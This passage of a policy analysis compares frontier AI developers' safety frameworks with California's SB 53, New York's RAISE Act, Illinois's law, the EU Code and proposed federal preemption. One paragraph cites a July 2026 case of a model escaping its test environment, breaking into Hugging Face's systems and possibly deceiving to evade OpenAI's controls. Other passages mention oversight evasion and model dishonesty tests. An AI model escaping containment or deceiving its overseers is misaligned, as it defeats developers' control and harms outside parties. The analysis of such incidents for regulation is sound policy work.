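Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July 2026, and was still linking to version 3.4 in a safety report that September. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which may be sincere but isn't binding. Version 3.2 is a firmer improvement because it lets the Trust demand an outside review of any risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also weakened one commitment. Version 3.0 promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest.

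The revisions to the automated research threshold matter most, because that threshold determines when a model counts as highly capable. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of the second test, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that growth into one, for 9 × 9 = 81 times.

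Suppose, to take an invented case, that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the total only matches the old trend, so the second test isn't met. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant pace is no sign of that. This is a reasonable definition of a runaway, but it means AI could be doing a large share of Anthropic's research before the policy requires either a delay or an outside review.

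### Does separation protect ambition or avoid enforcement?

A company can use a separate voluntary text to make promises that would be legally risky in its framework. Anthropic's record shows why this might be useful. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If SB 53 had applied to that policy, each lapse could have been a violation. A careful lawyer would have advised writing "regularly" instead of "every three months", and might have advised against the disclosure.

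But Anthropic's remedy was to extend the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline rushed the testing, which may well be true, but the change shows that a company can loosen a voluntary promise under pressure without involving any attorney general.

The less charitable view is that separation puts the strongest promises where no regulator can enforce them. The recurring risk reports, the outside reviews and the coverage of automated research are all in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic stopped publishing risk reports, it would not breach its SB 53 framework unless that framework repeats the promise. The public would lose access to the information in those reports, but regulators would still receive some of it. Williams and Freund find the reports broadly similar to the summaries that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state and to the reports that the Code requires for the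 AI Office.

The legal status of Anthropic's pause pledge probably made little difference to the decision to drop it, although that decision looks like the strongest evidence for this view. In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensifies. Less than ten weeks later it dropped the pledge, its best-known commitment, because of competition, and did so openly with a long explanation. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required a published justification, and Anthropic published one the same day. The law would have mattered only if the company had released a model without adequate safeguards while the pledge was still in force.

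Anthropic also seems willing to have these subjects regulated. In June 2026 it proposed binding duties for frontier developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposal covers four risks, including hacking, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold, and automated research, which SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless a federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in its proposal. A proposal commits Anthropic to little, and rules that bind competitors would solve the problem Anthropic says it has. Still, the proposal at least partly answers Williams and Freund, who had complained in March that the company's own argument obliged it to push harder for regulation.

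Competition explains the changes in Anthropic's voluntary policy better than either view of the separation does. Freedom from liability seems to have allowed more disclosure, since the risk reports go further than California requires. But it has not produced stronger promises of restraint, and the voluntary policy weakened on restraint within weeks of the separation. Whatever the motive, a California prosecutor starts with the compliance framework and has to find another way to enforce the voluntary commitments.

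### Could California reach the voluntary policy anyway?

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the most plausible way to enforce Anthropic's voluntary promises, as it is with OpenAI's older policy. A false claim in the scaling policy, a risk report or a web page could violate the ban. Anthropic's narrower use of "catastrophic risk" would be a weak defence, because almost anything that threatens civilisation would also kill more than 50 people.

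The ban applies much more clearly to statements of fact than to promises. If Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it monitored all internal use of a model, and it didn't, that would be a false statement. But if it promised a report by August and changed its mind in July, the promise would have been true when made. The good-faith exception also helps Anthropic. Its 2025 proposal for federal legislation was similar, and would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework, so that enforcement would focus on purposeful misconduct.

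A broken promise could still become a false statement if the company keeps advertising it. Anthropic's transparency page says that it publishes risk reports every three to six months. If nine months passed without one, that sentence would be false, Anthropic would know it, and the attorney general could argue that it misled the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could end the problem by deleting the sentence. The same page describes the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". A reader could easily take this to mean that outsiders review every report, but the policy guarantees a review only in narrow cases or when the Trust asks for one. The wording is probably too vague for a court to find it misleading, but the ban covers this kind of statement.

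The attorney general could also argue that the scaling policy is an SB 53 framework, since it contains protocols for managing catastrophic risks and Anthropic concedes that it "may serve some regulatory requirements". OpenAI was exposed to this argument in early 2026 because it had no separate document for complying with the law. The argument would probably fail against Anthropic, which had designated a separate framework before the law took effect. If it succeeded, every promise in the voluntary policy would become enforceable, and other developers would have a strong reason to withdraw theirs.

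## How do the other developers' documents differ, inside and outside the EU Code?

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's Code, so their documents can't show what a similar company would write without it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Comparing texts that apply everywhere can therefore test whether companies that accepted the Code promise more than Meta does. The comparison is rough because there are very few companies and each chose whether to sign.

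### Who signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, since updated) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight lesser-known names were no longer listed and one was new, but the best-known developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, were on both lists. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission considers the safety and security chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most of the signatures give no information about frontier safety.

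xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the company's reasons from a post on X. xAI said it supported AI safety but thought that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. The September list still shows xAI under that one chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

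Meta declined to sign any of the EU Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and had still not signed in September 2026. By refusing, it gave up the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that signatories could expect. The AI Act's safety duties generally bind non-signatories too, as METR notes, so Meta must prove its compliance by other means.

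So there is no clean comparison group of large developers subject only to California's rules. Comparing Meta with the others shows at most what the Code adds for a company that already has to think about the Act and SB 53.

### Manipulation before and after

In November 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute compared five American developers' frameworks with the Code's measures. The comparison is most useful on harmful manipulation, which only the Code covers. The table adds the document each company published in 2026.

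| Developer | Signed the Code? | Document in the November 2025 comparison | Manipulation listed? | Document from 2026 | Manipulation listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All of it | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Version 3.1 (April) | Yes |
| OpenAI | All of it | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | No | Frontier Governance Framework (May) | Yes |
| Anthropic | All of it | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | No | Frontier Compliance Framework (March) | Yes |
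| xAI | Safety chapter only | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No | Frontier AI Framework (June) | Yes |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | No | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April) | No |

One of the four signatories listed manipulation in November 2025, and all four did by summer 2026. Meta rewrote its framework in the same period and left manipulation out, although it added loss of control, which both SB 53 and the Code cover. We would expect this pattern if the Code had led the signatories to add manipulation.

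Five companies are too few to rule out coincidence, though. If signing made no difference and one of the five happened to omit manipulation, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was also the only one that hadn't signed.

The dates make coincidence less likely. xAI agreed to the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025, but its frameworks of August and December 2025 don't cover manipulation. It added the category on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI had added it in May. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index dates Anthropic's compliance framework to March and marks manipulation as new there. This makes it more likely that an update added the category, though it could be new only to the index, which had previously compared Anthropic's voluntary policy. Signing alone seems to have changed little, and the prospect of fines probably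 did more.

Google's case is hard to interpret because it listed manipulation before anyone could be fined. It published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code came out, so the Code may have influenced it. But Google said it chose its risks based on early research into which ones could lead to severe harm, and it may well have added manipulation without the Code.

None of the four signatories has done much with the manipulation category. OpenAI's document sets no tiers for it. Google has one level and Anthropic has two, and both companies describe theirs as exploratory. xAI's document has passages on how it addresses weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none on how it addresses manipulation.

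### How xAI's text changed with its audience

xAI published three frameworks in less than a year, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on differences between companies. The version of August 2025 predates SB 53. xAI (2025) issued the next on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and declared in it that the framework complied with SB 53. The same file ends with a disclosure about training data that another California law required. xAI (2026) then built its June framework on the Code, citing it in footnotes, and left out any mention of California's law.

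xAI has changed how it defines catastrophe. In August 2025 it was concerned with events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it quoted SB 53, which counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In June 2026 it gave no figure.

xAI's December framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. These limits weren't demanding, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 MASK tests would meet the second one. But anyone with the results could tell whether xAI had kept its word, and a prosecutor could use that in a case.

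The June framework omits both limits, the names of the tests, and the names of the outside organisations, such as RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, that had helped xAI decide which steps towards a weapon to block. It mentions "risk tiers" instead but doesn't set any out. The AI Office may have a fuller text, as it may for OpenAI. For the public, the text written with the stricter regulator in mind is harder to check than the one written for California.

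On other points the June framework is stronger:

- xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. In December it had reserved the right to release a model whose benefits outweighed the risks that a test had identified.
- It will carry out a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year, with smaller evaluations at certain trigger points, such as a serious incident.
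- It will keep a written security goal that names the attackers it wants to stop, including state-sponsored ones. The December version aimed only at a "motivated non-state actor".

These are close to the Code's own measures, and xAI applies them to its frontier models without limiting any of them to Europe. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The promise to withhold goes against this trend, but like OpenAI's similar promise, it depends entirely on what the company considers "acceptable".

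In December xAI promised to review risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model widely inside the company, and it discussed independent testing of its models' hacking skills. Its June text covers neither. The two documents share a title, so the June text has probably replaced the December one, although xAI could be keeping the older one in force for California. If it has been replaced, xAI's framework under SB 53 now lacks detail on some of the matters the law requires it to describe.

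Some changes between the two versions did not come from the law. In December xAI reported that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional, and it relied on training them to refuse. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring of live use. With models improving that quickly, xAI would have had to rewrite the passage under any rules.

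### Google, Meta and xAI on the eight points

The scores for Google and Meta are based on the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 description of their frameworks, and a dash again marks a point that the description doesn't cover. The xAI scores are based on its June framework.

| Point | Google, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Promised everywhere: weapons, hacking, automated AI research and misalignment; manipulation exploratory | Promised everywhere: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Promised everywhere: weapons, hacking, loss of control; manipulation mentioned without content |
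| Thresholds fixed in advance | Promised everywhere: capability levels, with warning levels set below them | Promised everywhere: three risk levels, with test scores for some cyber risks | Mentioned without content |
| Outside evaluation or audit | – | Mentioned without content: outside experts where necessary | Not mentioned |
| Internal use of models | Promised everywhere, but only for automated research and misalignment | Promised everywhere: internal release counts as deployment; an officer handles reports on internal use | Mentioned without content |
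| Security of model weights | Recommends a security level for each threshold | – | Promised everywhere |
| Who oversees | Mentioned without content: an "appropriate governance function" | Promised everywhere: the Chief AI Officer approves releases | Mentioned without content: unnamed "risk owners" |
| How often updated | Promised everywhere: at least yearly | – | Mentioned without content: "periodically" |
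| What is published | Mentioned without content: may inform governments in some cases | Promised everywhere: a report with each frontier release | Mentioned without content: results "documented" |

Meta, the company that refused to sign the Code, makes concrete promises on five points, Google on four and xAI on two. These totals depend on judgement calls and on what the Future of Life Institute chose to record, so a difference of one isn't meaningful. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that signatories promise more across the board, since their only advantage is in the list of risks.

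Google's entry on weight security doesn't fit the scoring well. For each of its thresholds, the company names one of RAND's security levels, where higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. It names level 3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. That is more specific than anything in OpenAI's document. But Google presents the levels as recommendations and adopts their goals without RAND's list of concrete measures, so an outsider has no list to check against.

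Google has become vaguer about oversight. The second version of its framework named the bodies that would approve a response when a model neared a threshold, including the AGI Safety Council. In the current version, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute found no named decision-maker, no executive responsible for risk and no audit function. Google promises the clearly allocated responsibilities that the Code asks for, but the public can't learn from the framework who holds them.

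In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), by contrast, Meta presented its new framework as more rigorous than the old one and announced a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The Future of Life Institute had found in November 2025 that Meta left release decisions to a leadership team without identifying its members, and that its framework had no channel for employees to report problems. The new version gives release decisions to the Chief AI Officer, makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the assessments, and promises that employees can report breaches anonymously without retaliation.

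Some of Meta's new wording comes from the laws. Its promise to protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" repeats a phrase from SB 53. Meta also promises its risk director enough "human, financial, and computational resources", the same three kinds of resource required in the Code, in the same order. Meta and the Code could have drawn on a common source, since companies share consultants and lawyers and METR's sample framework had been circulating for months. The simplest explanation is that Meta's lawyers read the Code while preparing to prove compliance with the AI Act by other means. If so, the Code shaped Meta's document even though Meta had rejected the Code, and the differences between Meta's document and the signatories' understate the Code's influence.

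The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts ranked these three frameworks in roughly the same order, giving Google a C, Meta a C– and xAI a D. The xAI grade deserves little weight because the panel graded the August 2025 text, which xAI had replaced in December, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### Reasons Meta might differ anyway

Meta's attitude to manipulation may explain why it refused to sign, instead of the other way round. If Meta didn't regard manipulation as a catastrophic risk, it had one more reason to reject a code that listed it. Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram, where much of the world's political persuasion happens, so it could have found a public duty to assess large-scale manipulation more awkward than Anthropic would. This is speculation, but comparing the documents can't rule it out.

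The frameworks are also older than the laws. Meta's 2026 list of risks is the 2025 list with loss of control made a full category, and Google's still has the structure of its earlier versions. Much of what a company promises today reflects what its safety team believed in 2024. A change that follows a rule, as with manipulation at xAI, is therefore much safer evidence of the rules' effect than a difference between two companies at a single date.

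The case for the Code's influence would be much stronger if Meta signed the Code and then added manipulation to the risks its document covers, or if a signatory withdrew and dropped it. Meta's current omission of manipulation would mean less if the Commission accepted Meta's other proof of compliance without asking for a manipulation assessment, because the Code's list would then be optional in practice.

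### Signing without publishing

Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the whole Code and the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from it by July 2026 and gave it an F in that category. This may not be a breach, because the Code doesn't always require developers to publish even a summary.

The American signatories in the comparison all have a public document, which SB 53 requires of large developers. In the 2026 texts, the extra risk category probably comes from the EU and the duty to publish from California. But SB 53 can't fully explain why these documents are public, because all five American companies were publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law existed.

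Amazon and Microsoft could help separate the Code's influence from that of the state laws. Both signed the whole Code, but the CSIS count of models above 10²⁶ operations includes none of theirs, so they may need a framework under EU rules but not under California law. If their documents follow the Code closely but contain few commitments on internal use or publication, the state laws probably explain those commitments in other developers' documents. However, the count is rough, and either company could already have a model above the threshold.

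### Do the rules reach Chinese developers?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework in November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none in July 2026 either. None of the three appears on the Commission's list. So far the American and European rules have had no visible effect on what Chinese developers publish.

The law may not cover Chinese developers. By CSIS's estimates, no Chinese model has passed the states' threshold. The EU's lower threshold could bring some of these developers under the AI Act if they deploy their models in the EU, but enforcement would then depend largely on how willing the Commission is to pursue a company with few assets in Europe.

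In 2024 all three signed a different text, a set of safety commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories commit to defining realistic risk baselines, putting a named leader in charge of AI safety, running regular security tests, and strengthening their assessment of misuse in frontier fields. These commitments overlap with what SB 53 requires a framework to describe, but the signatories have published no account of how they carry them out.

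Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it has a formal policy for models that exceed its threshold of unacceptable risk. The policy requires the company to notify a regulator promptly, but not anyone else.

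## Do governments copy each other's stricter or weaker rules?

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws within ten months of one another, and the laws share long stretches of copied wording. On most points each new law has been at least as strict as the one before it, although California's and New York's bills both ended up weaker than their earlier drafts.

### California settles on disclosure

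Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the strictest proposal of the period, in September 2024. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill that followed, SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, outside audits and shutdown ability, all of which SB 53 left out. It would also have required reasonable safeguards before release, banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state agency to oversee developers.

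California's SB 1047 went well beyond European law. The bill included a mandatory shutdown power and duties for companies that rent out computing clusters, and CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered either. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols before a catastrophe happened, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He convened an expert group, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put those recommendations into SB 53.

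SB 53 became stricter in committee before it was later weakened. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly committee added yearly outside audits of whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also added a requirement that developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It approved the bill 9–0 over renewed objections from the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

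Seven weeks later, SB 53 no longer required audits. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 5 September text, lists thirteen recent changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Some of the less noticeable changes may matter as much as the loss of the audits. The July text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but by September they had to report a theft only if it caused harm. The July text also required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, whereas the final law has them send confidential summaries to the state. One change made the rules stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries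 to more than 50.

The Assembly had changed the bill so much that the committee heard it again on 11 September. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's law came out weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. A letter from three trade groups, reproduced in the legislature's analysis, fits that account. The groups thanked legislators for the recent amendments and asked for more, including at least 60 days to correct a violation. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without a law, competition would give developers a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

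### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished its own bill. The party votes listed in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's close reading of the bill, add up to 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. An earlier amendment had removed the bill's outside audits and whistleblower protections. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

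A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for changes, which the legislature then passes separately. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the RAISE Act's whole text with California's or to veto the bill. She and Bores agreed on a text that is mostly California's but keeps several of New York's provisions.

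The table compares the bill as passed, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026). A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one.

| Clause | As passed in June 2025 | As amended | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Lost |
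| Safeguards | Put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment | Describe mitigations and follow one's own framework | Weaker |
| The safety document | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk; senior staff responsible for compliance | Ten matters, described "in detail" | Weaker |
| Official access | State officials can demand a nearly unredacted copy | No such right, though the new office may require developers to send in frameworks | Weaker |
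| Test results | Keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Publish summaries with each new model | Mixed |
| Reportable incidents | Theft of weights, failed controls or unprompted behaviour, if it shows increased risk | Theft of weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt; some deception by models | Weaker |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Stricter |
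| Size of a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Stricter |
| Internal use | Counts as deployment, with exceptions such as testing | Covered by the framework, with confidential summaries to the state | Mixed |
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Full duties above $500 million in revenue, lighter ones for other frontier developers | Mixed |
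| Distilled models | Covered if they cost more than $5 million in computing | Not covered | Lost |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | $1 million, then $3 million; no mention of court orders | Weaker |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Later |

New York's bill, as passed, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop such a release. Under the amended law, the attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report required information. A developer that releases a dangerous model while fully complying with its own weak framework breaks no rule in the amended law.

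It is less clear how much this would have mattered in practice. *RTFB the RAISE Act* called the original "centrally a transparency bill" and insufficient on its own, because it left the tests and safeguards to the developers. A court would also have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for a technology with few agreed tests. I expect the ban would have affected few releases, mainly those where a company's own tests had found something alarming, which are also the cases where a ban is most useful.

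The change to incident reports would have affected more ordinary cases. If a criminal group copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the bill as passed would almost certainly have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours, because such a theft increases the risk of a catastrophe. Under the amended law, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone dies or is injured.

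The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. A model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems fits the original definition well, because no user requested that behavior. Nobody was hurt, so under the amended definition the answer would probably depend on whether the model used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

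When a legislature copies a finished statute, it also copies the concessions that went into it. New York took this narrower definition of an incident from California, whose legislature had narrowed it in September, so New York didn't have to negotiate the change itself. The good-faith exception for misleading statements and the confidentiality for internal-use summaries also came from California.

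The amended law requires a public report with each new model, which had no equivalent in the original. It also requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whereas the original placed no duties on developers that fell short of its spending test. But because the amended law uses a revenue test, a new company that had raised $5 billion, spent $1 billion of it on training, and had nothing to sell yet would not need a framework. Under the original, it would have had every duty.

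New York also kept or added several provisions that California lacks. Besides setting a shorter deadline and a higher fine for repeat violations, it requires large developers to file disclosure statements and to pay for the office that administers the law. That office can adopt regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements, so it could require much more information without new legislation. It probably couldn't restore the ban on unsafe models, though.

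### Illinois puts the audit back

In 2026, Illinois could draw on existing laws in California and New York, and where they differed it usually took the stricter rule. It adopted New York's higher fine for repeat violations, its disclosure statements, and its rule that the state must agree to any change in the schedule for internal-use summaries. According to CSIS, Illinois also protects whistleblowers, which New York's law doesn't. The main exception is that Illinois follows California in requiring developers to describe their practices, without New York's requirement that they do so "in detail".

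Illinois then added the yearly audit. It closely resembles the one the California committee approved in July 2025. In both, an outsider checks whether the developer has followed its own document. The Illinois audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. Whether or not the clause came from the California draft, a provision that fails in one state can become law in another a year later.

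Other governments have also wavered on requiring third-party scrutiny. California added a requirement and then removed it, and the sponsors of New York's bill dropped theirs before the first vote. CSIS notes that the AI Act doesn't mandate outside evaluation, and that companies complained when the Code went further. A pending Michigan bill includes mandatory audits, which CSIS thinks could be removed as California's were.

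CSIS also says the Illinois law puts duties on auditors as well as developers, with possible penalties, and that this could deter the small independent groups that a market in audits would need. The concern is reasonable, because the audit clause will do little if only a few large firms with existing ties to the industry are willing to take the work.

### Harmonisation, a Sacramento effect or lock-in?

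Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, read New York's amendment as harmonisation. New York copied much of California's text, so developers don't yet face the heavy extra burden that opponents of state regulation expected from a patchwork of conflicting laws.

Phillips-Robins and Singer are clearly right about how many different rules a company faces, but that doesn't settle whether the shared rule is strict enough. They acknowledge that neither law gives officials a method for analysing the reports they receive, and they think the laws could turn out to be merely symbolic.

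In *The new frontier*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's amendment a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". New York's legislators introduced their version of the text 99 days after Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The amendment is a very clear case of the de jure effect.

The name could mislead, though. In the car emissions case, other states moved up to California's strict rule. Here, New York's legislature had passed the stricter rule, and the state then moved most of the way down to California's. New York still ended up with a stricter rule than it had a year earlier, when no state had a frontier law.

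Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something closer to the original bill, or she might have vetoed it and left New York without a frontier AI law. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that she didn't publicly explain why she wanted the change, and suggest that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. SB 53, which another Democratic governor had just signed, gave her a safe alternative to both options.

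CSIS, the most pessimistic source, finds that the strictest proposals failed and that the bills that became law mirror what the industry already does. Bills lose their most controversial provisions as they advance, and CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", with New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly shifting towards it. CSIS sees the result as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

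The lock-in account explains New York's law well but Illinois's poorly. Developers can't say that the audit Illinois requires merely repeats their existing practice, and no other state had enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers. I think California's text instead became a floor that later legislatures could easily adopt and could also build on, though this rests on only three laws. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations also support this view, because they would bring back versions of the independent testing and shutdown power that California had rejected.

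A more favourable explanation is that the states settled on light rules because disclosure was a sensible place to begin. The American Enterprise Institute's 2026 report on frontier regulation implies this by calling mandatory transparency the right starting point. If disclosure is a first step, states should add requirements as they learn from the disclosures. If it is the most that the industry will tolerate, later additions should keep disappearing before the final vote, as they did in California and New York in 2025.

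### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

All three state laws contain a clause that would let a federal standard replace some of the state's own requirements. No such standard is available yet. Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive AI framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the clauses, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (1 September 2026).

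New York's clause works in several steps:

1. The state office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements for reporting incidents must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal text instead.
3. While it does so, it counts as complying with New York's reporting rule, but it must send the state copies of its federal reports.
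4. If it falls short of the federal standard, it has violated New York law.
5. If the federal text stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

California's clause has the same structure as New York's, and both are limited to incident reports. (Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's as covering the state's requirements more generally, but its text doesn't support that.) In Illinois, a qualifying federal standard could also replace the framework and audit duties.

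For incident reports, these clauses are unlikely to lower the standard. If a federal agency required reports within five days, California could accept that rule in place of its own 15-day limit, and developers that switched would report ten days sooner. New York, which has a 72-hour limit, would have to either refuse the federal rule, leaving its own standard unchanged, or stretch the meaning of "substantially equivalent".

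The Illinois clause is riskier, because frameworks and audits are harder to compare than deadlines. A federal programme might have experts test each model without checking whether the company kept its promises. A state official who wanted to avoid a dispute with the federal government could call that equivalent to an Illinois audit. The statute leaves the decision to the state, so the protection depends on the official's judgement.

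Guidance documents are another possible weak point. A federal agency with no power to regulate AI developers could still publish guidance, and if a state designated it, it would become enforceable through state law for any developer that chose it. That isn't a problem if the guidance is demanding, but companies will have a strong incentive to lobby over its contents.

Morrison Foerster points out that the clauses also protect the state laws from federal preemption. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law by implication, for instance because the two conflict. There is less conflict when a state already accepts compliance with equivalent federal rules. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly displaced the state laws.

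### Would Washington freeze the standard?

Congress could override the state duties by statute, which is called express preemption, even if the federal rules that replaced them were weaker. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it, and a second attempt that year also failed.

The Trump administration then turned to an executive order, issued in December 2025, that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override the states' standards. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority. They add that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version did not.

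In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, is more detailed. According to CSIS, its section on frontier AI has the same main elements as the state laws, and the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS sees the draft as a sign that the states' approach has reached Congress. It is still undecided which state's version Congress would copy, and the choice matters now that Illinois requires audits and California doesn't.

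OpenAI has asked governments for a single set of rules at least twice, proposing a different text each time. In August 2025 it asked California to accept the EU's Code, which would have brought in a longer list of risks and outside evaluations for signatories. But signatories have to publish at most a summary, so Californians could have learned less about the companies based in their state. California's law recognises equivalent federal rules on incident reports but no foreign ones.

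In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint, describes its central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from legislating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. It couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline.

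The institute's main worry is that preemption could take effect as soon as the law did, while the evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors that the rest of the law depends on don't exist yet and would take years to put in place. If the state laws ended in 2027 and the federal system began working in 2029, developers would be subject to neither for two years. Congress could avoid this by letting the state laws lapse only when the federal system was running.

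Anthropic's proposal gives the government more power than OpenAI's blueprint from the same month, since officials could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. But both companies support federal rules, and OpenAI would accept audits as part of them. They seem to want a single predictable standard, which in OpenAI's case would also be final, more than they want the weakest standard available.

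A final federal standard has a drawback if the states are still improving their laws. Most of Newsom's November recommendations could not become law during a three-year block on state rules for AI development. A federal law modelled on the strictest state text could raise the national standard when it passed and still leave it lower in 2029 than the states would have made it.

### Who has copied the AI Act?

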